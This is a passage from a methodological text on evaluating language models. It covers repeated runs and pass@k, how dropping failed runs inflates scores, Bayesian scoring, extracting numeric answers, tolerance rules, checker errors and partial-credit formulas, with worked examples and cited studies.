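Model A's three runs might score 70%, 60% and 65%. Reporting only the 70% differs from reporting pass@3, which takes the best result on each question and is 75% here. Reporting the best run is another case of the winner's curse from the section on pre-tests. On a fixed set of twenty questions, Model B's single-run scores have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so the best of three runs is on average about 4.7 points too high and the best of ten about 8.5. A model that gives the same answers every time gains nothing from extra runs, so reporting the best run favours inconsistent models and evaluators with money for more attempts.

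Leaving out failed runs can have a larger effect. If nine of Model A's 21 wrong answers were unreadable and the evaluator dropped them, the model's score would rise from 65% to 76% (39 out of 51). Dropping runs also makes it easier for a model to succeed on every run that remains. A model that solves a question 60% of the time has a 22% chance of solving it in all of three runs, but a 36% chance of solving it in both of two.

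Whether a failed run counts against a model should depend on whether the model caused the failure. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 questions with 50 runs each. They repeated requests that failed because of an error in the connection or the provider's service, and planned to report such errors separately. They counted refusals, badly formatted replies and replies that the model cut short as failures, reasoning that a program can't use an unreadable reply any more than a wrong one.

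In their results on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the gap between GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on the scoring method. Each model gave 15,000 replies, with 771 format failures for GPT-5.5 and 1,352 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower when these failures were counted as wrong and 1.4 points lower when they were dropped. Under the benchmark's looser marking, which ignores surface formatting, it scored only 0.04 points lower.

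*Pseudowords as probes* excluded invalid answers and reported how many trials remained. For Minerva-7B, a small model, between 2,082 and 2,577 of the nearly 3,000 trials in each condition were left. Exclusion is reasonable there because the study measured whether a model chose the same option as people did, and an invalid answer is not a choice. But the result then describes only the items the model answered validly, and readers can allow for this only because the paper reports the counts.

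### Why rankings can settle after two runs

*Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) examines how many runs a small research team needs. The researchers gave eight models 105 mathematics problems from seven fields, in Spanish and English, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Each model attempted every problem three times in each of the four settings, at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers marked the answers by hand. Models from the GPT-4 family changed their answers between runs on about 35% of the problems, and Grok-4 did so on about 10%.

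The researchers compared the rankings from single runs with a ranking based on the majority vote over all three runs. Ten of the twelve single-run rankings (83%) put at least one pair of models in a different order. They report that using two runs removed about 83% of these inversions, and they recommend two as an economical default. But the average standard error fell by only about 5%, from 2.88 points with one run to 2.85 with two and 2.73 with three.

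Repeated runs can make rankings stable without making the scores much more certain for new questions. The models' order on a fixed set of questions is uncertain only because results vary between runs, and repetition reduces that uncertainty.

Suppose Model B's true lead over Model A on the twenty questions of the running example is 5 points. With the variances from the last section, Model B comes out ahead about 73% of the time after one run each, 86% after three and 97% after ten. But even after ten runs, the standard error of the difference on new questions is about 8.2 points. The evaluator can be fairly sure which model is better on these twenty questions without knowing which would score higher on another twenty.

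The two headline numbers are weaker evidence than this reasoning. The reference ranking is built from the same three runs that are compared with it, so any two runs already contain two thirds of its data, and all three agree with it by definition. The paper cites a plot for the effect of two runs, but the plot shows only single runs and the three-run ranking. A fairer test would compare each ranking with one from separate runs.

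The published 5% is also hard to interpret because it matches neither of the reductions that three runs might be expected to give. The researchers say the standard error falls roughly with the square root of the number of runs, which would mean a 42% reduction. That would be right for the same 105 problems. For new problems, the average consistency they report (an intraclass correlation of 0.68) implies a reduction of about 11%.

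When the researchers compared models with a baseline model, no difference gained or lost statistical significance between one run and three. These differences were large, so the same may not hold for models with similar scores.

### Success on every run and every variant

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how dependable models are on easy tasks. Its benchmark has 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to get all four versions right across repeated attempts, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

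Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with a low failure rate on single tries can still fail most tasks with many steps. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, independently, and the model never corrects a mistake, it will fail a 23-step task slightly more than half the time.

The fall from about 97% to 86% comes partly from scoring families instead of prompts, not only from variation between runs. Sixteen prompts that a model always fails are 3% of all prompts, but if each belongs to a different family, they make 12% of families fail. A model could therefore lose most of these points while giving the same answers every time. Kelly and colleagues also report a lenient family score, which was 100% for all five models, and treat the gap between the two family scores as a measure of unreliability.

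If passing a family takes sixteen right answers, four for each version, a model with 97% accuracy and independent failures would pass only 61% of families. The observed pass rate of 86% suggests that the failures are concentrated in a few families, which mean accuracy alone would not show.

The 86% comes from families that each started from a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so it is not a general success rate for easy questions. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes testing to discover faults from testing to assess reliability, which needs questions representative of a particular use. Humanity's First Exam is designed to find faults, so someone who wants a model's failure rate in their own work needs to sample that work.

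Requiring success on every run can also reveal differences between models in very small tests. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 solvable problems in each of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three, although the intervals for their first-run scores overlapped.

### What a mean hides

The mean also hides changes that cancel out. Xu and Wu compared newer models with older ones and counted a question as reliably improved or regressed if the difference was statistically significant and the success rate had changed by at least 20 points. All nine comparisons (three pairs of models on three benchmarks) included changes in both directions. On hard olympiad mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4, with 17% of the questions reliably improved and 6% reliably regressed. On IFBench, GPT-5.6 Sol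 scored only 2 points lower than GPT-5.4, but 10.7% of the questions had improved and 13.3% had regressed.

When Xu and Wu shuffled the model labels 1,000 times, their procedure found almost no reliable changes, so chance explains very little of their original result. However, they had chosen benchmarks on which the models scored neither nearly perfectly nor very badly, and the shares would probably be smaller on other tests.

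A company that replaces one model with another may care more about which calculations stop working than about the average. Three runs per model can suggest which calculations these are but cannot establish it. Model B solved two questions every time that Model A always failed. For three successes against none in three, the Fisher test that Xu and Wu used gives a probability of 0.10 that chance alone would produce so large a difference in either direction. This is the largest difference possible with three runs per model, so no single question can reach the usual 5% threshold, even before correcting for testing twenty questions at once. The evaluator can publish how many runs were right on each question, which takes little space and lets readers calculate any of the four summaries.

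### A Bayesian version of the mean

Hariri and colleagues propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate. Before seeing any results, they treat every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each question. For right-or-wrong answers, this amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A question with c right answers in R runs then has an estimated success rate of (c + 1)/(R + 2), and the model's score is the average over all questions. If a is the ordinary mean, the Bayesian score is

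(1 + R × a) / (R + 2).

Model A's 65% becomes 59% and Model B's 70% becomes 62%. Since the formula always rises with a, models with the same number of runs rank in the same order as they do by the ordinary mean. The method adds a measure of uncertainty that stays above zero even when all the results agree. Here it is about 3.8 points for each model.

The paper has two rules for declaring a winner. The first requires that the models' 95% intervals do not overlap. The second divides the difference between the scores by √(σ₁² + σ₂²), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the scores' uncertainties, and requires a result of at least 1.645, which corresponds to 95% confidence that the higher-scoring model is better. With three runs on twenty questions, the first rule requires a difference of about 25 points between the ordinary means, and the second about 15. The difference between Models A and B is too small to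 meet either rule, and the second calculation gives 71% confidence that Model B is better on these questions. An evaluator should choose one rule before seeing the scores.

To test the method, the researchers ran 11 models 80 times each on four sets of 30 competition problems. After ten runs, the Bayesian ranking had a rank correlation above 0.90 with the ranking from all 80 runs on every set. On two sets, it took about 44 and 27 runs on average to match that ranking exactly and keep matching it, while the best version of pass@k took about 70 and 49. On AIME 2025, the ranking had not settled after 80 runs.

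This is good evidence for using many runs, but the evidence for the Bayesian calculation is less clear, because the ordinary mean produces the same rankings. The comparison with pass@k is also somewhat unfair, because the reference ranking is the mean over 80 runs and pass@k measures something else. The two can disagree without either being wrong. For example, a programmer who can test every attempt may reasonably prefer the model with the higher pass@k.

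A more serious objection is that the method assumes all success rates are equally likely. Most questions in the running example, like most problems in the LeetCode study from the last section, gave the same result every time, which suggests that many success rates are close to 0 or 1. With only three runs, the imaginary results pull the estimates far from these extremes. A model that gets all sixty answers right scores 80%, with a 95% interval from about 73% to 87%, which excludes its actual score of 100%. With 80 runs per question, a model that gets every answer right scores 99%. Bayesian scores from different numbers of runs therefore can't be compared directly, just as pass@3 can't be compared with pass@10, though the ordinary mean can be recovered from each Bayesian score.

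An evaluator can replace the uniform assumption with earlier results, such as those from an older version of the model. In simulations by Hariri and colleagues, using one to four earlier runs improved the ranking when there were few new runs, but using eight or sixteen made it worse when there were more. The researchers also warn that someone could pick earlier results to favour a model, and ask evaluators to document the ones they use. The grouped model of Bowyer and colleagues estimates from the data how much success rates vary, so the assumption doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

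The method extends to graded results, such as wrong, close and exact, with a weight for each grade. It adds one imaginary result for every grade. If the weights are 0, 0.5 and 1, a model that is exactly right in all three runs scores 0.75 on that question, compared with 0.80 when there are only two grades. The extra grade lowers the score even if no answer falls into it. With eleven equally spaced grades from 0 to 1, the eleven imaginary results outnumber the three real ones, and the same perfect record scores only 0.61. Rankings under one set of grades are unaffected, but the scores are a poor measure of accuracy when there are many grades and few runs.

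Hariri and colleagues tried twelve ways of grading that also considered factors such as format and confidence. The best model stayed first under every one they highlight, while some models in the middle changed places. The researchers state that their intervals cover chance variation in a finite number of runs and do not correct for a poor choice of questions or grades. The calculation treats the questions as fixed, so an evaluator who wants to generalize to new ones still needs the between-question variance from the last section.

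## When a decimal answer counts as correct

So far we have assumed that the evaluator can tell right answers from wrong ones. A short program does this for decimal answers, and each of its steps can go wrong.

Suppose one of the twenty questions asks for the profit margin, in percent, of a shop that made £9.30 on sales of £250. The correct answer is 3.72%. A model replies, "The margin is 9.30/250 = 0.0372, or 3.72%, on sales of £250." A human marker would accept this. But the scoring program has to extract a number from the reply, convert it to the right unit, perhaps round it, and compare it with the stored answer.

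### From a reply to a number

A program that takes the last number in this reply gets 250, and one that takes the first gets 9.30. Many programs therefore try several patterns in a fixed order. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes such an order for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The program first looks for the benchmark's own answer marker, then for a boxed answer, then for the words "the answer is", and only then takes the last number. Evaluators can avoid most extraction errors by asking models to put the answer alone on the last line.

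*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) measured how much extraction matters on multiple-choice questions about images. Of the thirteen scoring programs that came with one benchmark, MMAD, eleven kept the last option letter in a reply and two kept the first. This difference changed one reasoning model's accuracy by 9.5 points. When a program found no letter, choosing the option with the most similar spelling instead of marking the reply wrong raised two models' scores by 21 and 22 points. The other three models always gave a clear letter, so their scores stayed the same. A guessed decimal is much less likely to be right than a guessed option, so this kind of inflation should be smaller in the running example.

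Failed extraction can still lower scores, and it affects some models more than others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, on a set of easy science questions, a pattern-matching program found no answer in 98.7% of replies from the smallest EuroLLM model, compared with 0.0% for the nine-billion-parameter model in the same family.

A grading program has to convert percentages to decimals before comparing answers. If the correct answer is 3.72% and the program just deletes percent signs, it will reject 0.0372, which is the same number. If the evaluator adds 0.0372 to the list of accepted answers, the program will also accept "0.0372%", which is a hundred times too small.

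Some benchmarks also check units. *WirelessBench* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test on wireless networks, converts answers to common units and gives no credit for a mismatch. For example, 30 dBm is a power of one watt, while 30 dB is a ratio of 1,000, so they are different quantities even though the number is the same. The benchmark also gives zero when the powers of ten differ. Taken literally, that rule rejects 9.99 when the correct answer is 10.01, because in scientific notation the first is 9.99 × 10⁰ and the second is 1.001 × 10¹.

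Rounding causes disagreements of its own. Most schools teach that 0.125 rounds to 0.13, but Python gives 0.12 because it rounds exact halves to the even digit. Rounding both numbers before comparing them also creates arbitrary boundaries. To two decimals, 3.7249 and 3.7251 become 3.72 and 3.73 and do not match, although they differ by only 0.0002, while 3.7151 and 3.7249 both become 3.72 despite being almost fifty times as far apart. It is safer to leave the model's answer unrounded and check how far it is from the correct answer.

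### Four rules for comparing numbers

Let t be the stored truth and x the model's answer.

- **Exact match** requires x = t. If the program compares text, "3.720" fails against "3.72"; if it compares numbers, it passes.
- **Absolute tolerance** accepts x if |x − t| ≤ a, for a fixed amount a such as 0.01.
- **Relative tolerance** accepts x if |x − t| ≤ r × |t|, for a fixed share r such as 1%.
- **Agreement to s significant figures** requires x and t to be equal after rounding to s digits, counted from the first digit that is not zero.

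| Truth | Answer | Exact match | Within 0.01 | Within 1% | Within 5% | Same two significant figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.72 | 3.70 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 0.67 (for 2/3) | 0.6667 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2020 | 1960 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| 9.94 | 9.96 | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 0 | 0.001 | no | yes | no | no | undefined |

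In the second row, the absolute error is only 0.01, but the relative error is 20%. If the numbers are prices in pounds, the model is off by a penny, but if they are probabilities that a part will fail, it predicts a fifth more failures than there will be. An absolute tolerance suits quantities where an error of a given size matters equally whatever the correct value is, and a relative tolerance suits quantities that vary widely in size.

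The third row shows a fault in the answer key, which stores 2/3 as 0.67. The more precise answer 0.6667 is then 0.5% off, so it passes at a 1% tolerance but would fail at 0.1%. Storing 0.666667 instead fixes this, but then a model that rounds to 0.67 fails at 0.1%. If the question asks for two decimals, the absolute tolerance has to be at least 0.005, the largest error that correct rounding can cause.

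A 5% tolerance on the year 2020 accepts anything from 1919 to 2121. *ChartQAPro* (2025), a chart-reading test, therefore allows 5% on other numbers but requires an exact match for years. *MMhops-R1* (2025) accepts answers within one year of the correct one. Relative errors mean little on any scale with an arbitrary zero. An answer of 21 °C instead of 20 °C is 5% off, but the same error is 0.3% in kelvin.

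The problem is worse with logarithmic units. An answer of 31.5 dBm instead of 30 dBm is also 5% off, but it overstates the power by 41%. Tong and colleagues list dBm as the base unit for such answers, so if their program compares dBm values directly, this answer would still get most of the credit.

The relative error in a percentage also depends on which share the question asks for. If a model answers that 97% of parts pass inspection when 98% do, its relative error is about 1%. If the question asks for the share that fail, the same mistake gives 3% instead of 2%, a relative error of 50%.

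Requiring agreement to a fixed number of significant figures also allows a larger relative error for some answers than for others. With rounding to two figures, 1.14 counts as correct when the true answer is 1.06, an error of 7.5%, but 9.96 counts as wrong when the true answer is 9.94, an error of 0.2%.

When the truth is zero, the relative tolerance defined above accepts only an exact zero. If a program instead divides the error by the truth and compares the result with r, the rule is undefined. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the usual 5% formula in this second form, without any provision for a truth of zero. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) never lets the denominator fall below 0.00000001, which avoids the division by zero but accepts only answers within 0.0000000005, so in practice it demands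 an exact zero. A better solution is to combine the two tolerances and accept x if

|x − t| ≤ max(a, r × |t|).

With a = 0.005 and r = 1%, the absolute tolerance applies to truths below 0.5 and the relative one above.

A relative tolerance can also accept wrong answers when the correct answer is a large whole number. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker with a relative tolerance of only 0.01%. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct value was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer it judged when the correct value was 10,000 or more. Accepting an answer that is off by one is harmless for a distance in metres but wrong for a count.

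The most common tolerance in chart reading is 5%. *ChartAgent* (2025) lists nine earlier works on charts that use it and adopts it for that reason. *SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) uses it for numerical findings from data tables, with stricter matching for answers such as column names. A 5% tolerance makes sense for a value estimated from the height of a bar. For the profit margin, it would accept anything from 3.54% to 3.90%, which is very generous when the model only had to divide two numbers.

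### What a stricter tolerance costs different systems

Tong and colleagues scored the same systems under two rules. One gave full credit for errors up to 1% and partial credit for errors up to 10%. The other, which they call exact match, accepted errors up to 0.1%.

| System | Tolerant score | Nearly exact score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 68.00% | 51.82% | 16.18 |
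| GPT-4o, combining five attempts | 69.46% | 53.14% | 16.32 |
| ADAS | 62.32% | 52.07% | 10.25 |
| AFlow | 73.29% | 66.61% | 6.68 |
| The researchers' own system | 84.64% | 79.05% | 5.59 |

ADAS and AFlow are automatically designed agent systems from other teams. The researchers' own system could use one Python program for calculations and another for converting units. They explain that many of GPT-4o's answers were close but not exact, while answers checked with tools were mostly exact. This is plausible, since language models often make small errors in long calculations that a calculator would avoid.

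The choice of rule affects comparisons between systems. The researchers' system leads GPT-4o by 16.6 points under the tolerant rule and by 27.2 under the strict one. GPT-4o leads ADAS by 5.7 points under the tolerant rule but trails it by 0.25 points under the strict rule, although the published table still ranks GPT-4o higher.

The 16.18 points reflect both the change in tolerance and the removal of partial credit. The systems also differed in more than arithmetic, because the researchers built theirs together with the benchmark and it could look up signal quality that GPT-4o had to guess. They acknowledge both points and plan to test more tolerances, since two settings cannot show where the scores change most.

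They also classified GPT-4o's errors and attributed 23% to confused units or orders of magnitude. They describe these errors as invisible to exact matching. Exact matching does reject a power a thousand times too high, but it scores that answer zero, the same as a slightly inaccurate one. To find dangerous errors, an evaluator has to look at the size of the errors as well as the score.

### A study in which tolerance, format and judge all mattered

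Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, gave twelve models 406 questions on Indian financial regulation and scored the same replies in two ways. The first, which Pall calls strict, used a program to compare text and numbers. The second used a small language model, phi4-mini, to judge whether each reply agreed with the reference answer. For 62 yes-or-no questions, Pall used only the program's score.

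The correlation between the two rankings was −0.27, which is not statistically different from zero with twelve models. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked tenth under the program and first under the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89.7% under both but fell from first to ninth, because most of the other models scored higher under the judge.

The judge's instructions allowed rounding errors of up to 1%. Pall repeated the judging with a limit of 0.1% and again with no allowance for rounding.

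| DeepSeek-R1-Distill under the judge | No rounding allowed | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 95.6% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| Published rank, with ties sharing a rank | 2nd | 4th | 7th |
| Number of models with a higher score | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The wider tolerance alone cannot explain this model's drop from second place to seventh. Its score fell as the rule became more lenient, and so did the scores of ten other models. If only the tolerance had changed, no score could have fallen, because every answer within 0.1% is also within 1%. The new wording must have changed how the judge decided other cases. The experiment shows that a judge model is sensitive to its instructions, but it does not show how much a 1% tolerance affects scores. The published ranks also exaggerate the first step of the drop, since five models shared second place.

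An evaluator can isolate the effect of the tolerance by extracting the number from each answer once, then using an ordinary program to check it at every tolerance. Scores then cannot fall as the tolerance widens. *ChartAgent* reports a test of several tolerances in which accuracy rose as expected and the paper's own system scored highest at each one.

Pall's program and judge differ more because of format than because of tolerance. The program accepted an answer if its text was similar enough to the reference, or if both contained exactly the same set of numbers. A reply that shows its working contains extra numbers, so it fails the second test even when the result is right. The numerical questions included a request for working, but the general instructions were to give only the answer. After accounting for the task and the model, however, Pall found that reply length did not explain which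 rejected answers the judge accepted.

The program could also be too lenient. Its text test required a similarity of at least 0.72, and it rates "Rs. 33,000 crore" and "Rs. 19,000 crore" as about 0.86 similar. A wrong sum of money could therefore count as correct under the "strict" rule.

The judge, phi4-mini, was not a reliable standard either. A second judge model disagreed with it on 174 replies. Pall checked these by hand and agreed with phi4-mini on only 43% of them.

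The models also had different limits on reply length, from 200 to 2,048 tokens, and one had no limit. Pall reran eleven of them with a limit of 512 tokens. Ten of the strict scores changed by at most 4.2 points, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill rose from 75.1% to 85.7%, which moved it from last place to second among the eleven. A longer limit cannot explain the rise, because the model's first limit was 2,048, and Pall does not explain it. In the second run, Pall also stored complete replies instead of cutting them off after 200 to 500 characters, and used a different service to reach five of the models. The study's most dramatic example, a model that came last under one rule and tied for first under another, is therefore partly a result of how Pall ran that model.

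### Right answers that automatic checkers reject

Evaluators often use an existing program to compare mathematical answers instead of writing their own. Xin tested four such checkers by rewriting correct answers in ways that could not change their value. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of the checkers were the same program, Math-Verify, with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the cases. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused most of their mistakes. For example, both accepted the fraction 1/2 but rejected it when it was followed by a full stop. Similarly, in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), Math-Verify rejected the answer 1/4 because the model had used a command that prints the fraction larger.

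Xin compared how three checkers handled different number formats. One accepted every answer with a percent sign and the other two accepted none, though there were only 20 such answers. The result was the same for 326 answers in scientific notation. These figures don't show how many marks a real model would lose, because models use some of these formats more often than others.

Studies of real replies also find many false rejections. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of the checkers that developers use to reward models in training. Many of these checkers also score benchmarks. In one of those studies, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. *StudyBench* (2026) used a rule-based program first, then a judge model for everything the program rejected. Of all the answers accepted, the program accepted only 30% and the judge model accepted the rest. Many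 of the answers the program missed were rearranged equations or used different names for units, so it should miss a smaller share of correct answers when they are plain decimals.

Judge models more often accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, the set of competition problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A judge model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

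If c is a model's true accuracy, f the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, and g the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then the expected score is

c × (1 − f) + (1 − c) × g.

| True accuracy | Score from the rule-based checker | Score from the judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62.7% | 68.7% |
| 50% | 44.8% | 58.7% |
| Difference | 17.9 points | 10.0 points |

The judge's score for the stronger model is nearly right only because its two kinds of mistake almost cancel out. The judge also halves the difference between the models, because its mistakes multiply any difference by 1 − f − g. The rule-based checker gives both models scores that are too low but preserves most of the difference. The checker is clearly better for comparing models, provided that it makes mistakes equally often for all of them. A model that often ends its answers with a full stop would break that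 condition, and the full stops might also make it miss the cut-off in the pre-test.

### How strict the rule should be

The case for exact matching is strongest when another program will use the answer. If an invoice is a penny out, the accounts do not balance, even if the method was good. Pall makes this argument for software that checks compliance with regulations, where an answer in the wrong format would cause a failure. But the checker then has to require the same format as that software. If a score drops because Math-Verify rejects answers with a full stop, the lower score does not show how well the model would work with an accounting system that ignores full stops.

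A tolerance can help evaluators judge whether a model can solve the problem, since an answer of 3.70 instead of 3.72 suggests a sound method with early rounding. But a wrong method can also produce a small error. Suppose a question asks how much £1,000 grows to in three years at 2% annual compound interest. The correct answer is £1,061.21. A model that uses simple interest gets £1,060, which is only 0.11% off and passes with a 1% tolerance. If the question asks for the interest alone, the same mistake gives £60 instead of £61.21. That is about 2% off, so it fails with a 1% tolerance but passes with a 5% tolerance.

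A tolerance can therefore separate right methods from wrong ones on a given question only if it is larger than any error from permitted rounding and smaller than the error from any likely mistake. The evaluator can work out both kinds of error before running a model by solving the question once with rounding at every step and once with each common mistake. If the two ranges overlap, changing the wording or the numbers may separate them, as asking for the interest alone does here.

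For the running example, this suggests asking for two decimals, storing the correct answer with more digits, and accepting errors of up to 0.005 if every model has a calculator. For models without one, a tolerance of about 1% is defensible if no common mistake falls within it. Estimates from charts or rough engineering calculations can justify a tolerance of 5%. Counts and years usually need an exact match. An evaluator who thinks a near miss deserves a score between 0 and 1 also has to choose a partial-credit rule.

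*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, stores any tolerance with the reference answer it applies to. If there is no tolerance, an answer of 0.12 is marked wrong when the reference is 0.125. The evaluator can therefore choose a different rule for each question, and readers can see that the choice came before the results. Evstafev (2025), in *Token-by-Token Regeneration and Domain Biases*, instead left the decision to a judge model, which rated answers from 1 to 5. Ratings of 4 and 5 both counted as correct, and a rating of 4 covered "rounding errors", with no limit on their size.

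Setting the rule in advance matters because several tolerances are usually defensible, and an evaluator who tries them all can pick the one that favours a particular model. The checker also needs testing before the first run. The evaluator can give it the twenty stored answers with an added full stop, percent sign, unit or extra zero, along with some typical wrong answers, and fix the checker until it marks them all correctly.

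Publishing the extracted numbers lets readers apply other tolerances. *JevBench* (2026), which tests whether models' probability estimates are consistent with one another, stores the size of every error for this purpose. Its standard tolerance is 0.05. Between 0.03 and 0.1, none of its 21 models moved by more than four ranks. At 0.001 one model rose by 14 ranks, and at 0.2 a different one rose by 15. An evaluator with twenty stored truths and sixty answers per model can use a spreadsheet to check whether a ranking holds over a reasonable range of tolerances.

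## What partial credit for close answers rewards

With a 5% tolerance, an answer that is 4.9% off earns full marks and one that is 5.1% off earns nothing. Partial credit instead lowers the score gradually over a range of errors. The evaluator must choose how wide that range is and how fast the score falls within it.

### Three formulas

As in the last section, t is the stored truth and x is the model's answer. The relative error is e = |x − t| / |t|.

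*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced mean relative accuracy for VSI-Bench, a test released in December 2024 that consists of questions about videos of indoor spaces. Some questions call for estimates, such as the height of a stool, and exact matching ignores how close an estimate is. Mean relative accuracy is the share of ten tolerances, from 5% to 50% in steps of 5 points, that are larger than the estimate's relative error. An error of 3% is below all ten and scores 1.0, an error of 12% is below eight and scores 0.8, and an error of 30% is below four and scores 0.4. For a relative error e, written as a fraction, the score equals 1 − 2e rounded up to one decimal place, or zero if the error is 50% or more.

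A logarithmic score suits much rougher estimates. Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, collected Fermi problems, questions whose answers people can only estimate. In Fermi competitions, contestants lose a third of the points for each power of ten by which they miss. The researchers turned this into a continuous formula for positive numbers:

score = max(0, 1 − |log₁₀(x/t)| / 3).

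The third formula is a weighted average over tolerances. *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) used it in a system that improves a coding agent by writing new instructions after each failure. The formula checks an answer at tolerances of 0%, 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10%, and gives a tolerance τ the weight 1/(1 + 20τ). Divided by their sum, the weights are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. An answer that is 3% off passes only at 5% and 10%, so it earns 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25.

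| Answer when the truth is 100 | Mean relative accuracy | Logarithmic score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 103 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 112 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 130 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

For the shop's profit margin of 3.72%, an answer of 370 scores 0 under the first and third formulas but 0.33 under the logarithmic one. That much credit is reasonable for someone who guesses that a crowd of a million is ten thousand, but it makes no sense for a division that any calculator can do.

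Alzubi and colleagues used the weighted average only while their system was learning, and counted any answer that scored below 0.8 as a failure. An inexact number can earn at most 0.70, so it always failed, as it would under exact matching. They reported their results as accuracy at each tolerance separately. On 246 questions about US Treasury documents, the best version raised exact accuracy from 60.6% to 68.1%, but accuracy within 10% only from 79.7% to 82.4%. On balance, about two thirds of the gain in exact accuracy came from turning near misses into exact answers, which a single partial-credit score would not have shown.

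### When closeness reflects ability

The usual argument for partial credit is that ability comes in degrees, a close answer shows some ability, and a score should rise with ability. Most evaluators would accept that ability comes in degrees, at least for calculation and estimation. Whether the score should rise with ability depends on the user, since a near miss is useless for some jobs. The claim that a close answer shows ability is the weakest of the three, because an answer can be close for other reasons.

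The claim holds when a model has to estimate a square root without a calculator. The square root of 20 is 4.47 to two decimals. A model that uses only the fact that 5 × 5 is 25 might answer 5, which is 12% off and scores 0.8 under mean relative accuracy. One that also uses the fact that 4 × 4 is 16 can place the root about halfway between 4 and 5 and answer 4.5, which is less than 1% off. Dividing 20 by 4.5 and averaging the result with 4.5 gives 4.47. Each further step of a sound method brings the answer closer, so the size of the error shows roughly how far the model got. A model that instead halves 20 answers 10 and scores 0. However, mean relative accuracy gives both 4.5 and 4.47 full marks, so it doesn't reward the last step.

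In a probability puzzle, a close answer can come from wrong reasoning. A bag holds six red marbles and four blue ones, and someone takes out a blue one. The chance that the next marble is red is 6/9, or 2/3. A model that ignores the removal answers 6/10, which is 10% off and earns 0.8, although the question tests only whether the model accounts for the removal. The credit for this mistake depends on how many marbles the bag held at the start, because the relative error is always one divided by that number. The same mistake earns 0.5 with two red and two blue marbles, and 1.0 with 60 red and 40 blue.

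A model can also get close to the right answer without working it out. In the compound-interest question from the last section, a model that just copies the starting sum of £1,000 is 5.8% off and scores 0.9.

Kalyan and colleagues found a real case in which faulty reasoning scored higher than a correct method. They asked a model how many people are airborne over Europe at any moment, with a reference answer of 85,090. The model multiplied "around 10000 people airborne" by "around 10 stations in Europe" and got 100,000, which earned 0.98. When asked how many jelly beans fill a bucket, the same model correctly divided the volume of the bucket by the volume of a bean. But it had both volumes wrong, and its answer of 10 instead of 5,583 earned 0.00 in the published table (the formula gives 0.08). The researchers attributed partial scores like the 0.98 to lucky coincidence. The model was small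 by current standards, but a stronger model would get the same scores from the formula for the same answers.

An evaluator who wants to reward a sound method can have another model read the working and award points, but the scores depend on the scale it uses. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen numerical scales and converted the results to percentages. On 120 AIME problems, the average was 67.4% on a scale from 0 to 1, 70.7% from 0 to 5 and 71.0% from 0 to 100. Part of this difference could be variation between runs of the judge. The effect was larger for unusual scales, such as 0.74 to 1.48, and for tasks such as writing, where the judge has more discretion. A formula, by contrast, always gives the same answer the same score. For short calculations, an evaluator can also ask for one or two intermediate results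 and mark each right or wrong.

### The blind baseline

Suppose the true answers to five questions are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a model says 4 every time without reading them.

| True answer | Error of the answer 4 | Exact match | Mean relative accuracy | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 33% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0% | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 20% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.97 |
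| 6 | 33% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.94 |
| Average | | 20% | 48% | 95% |

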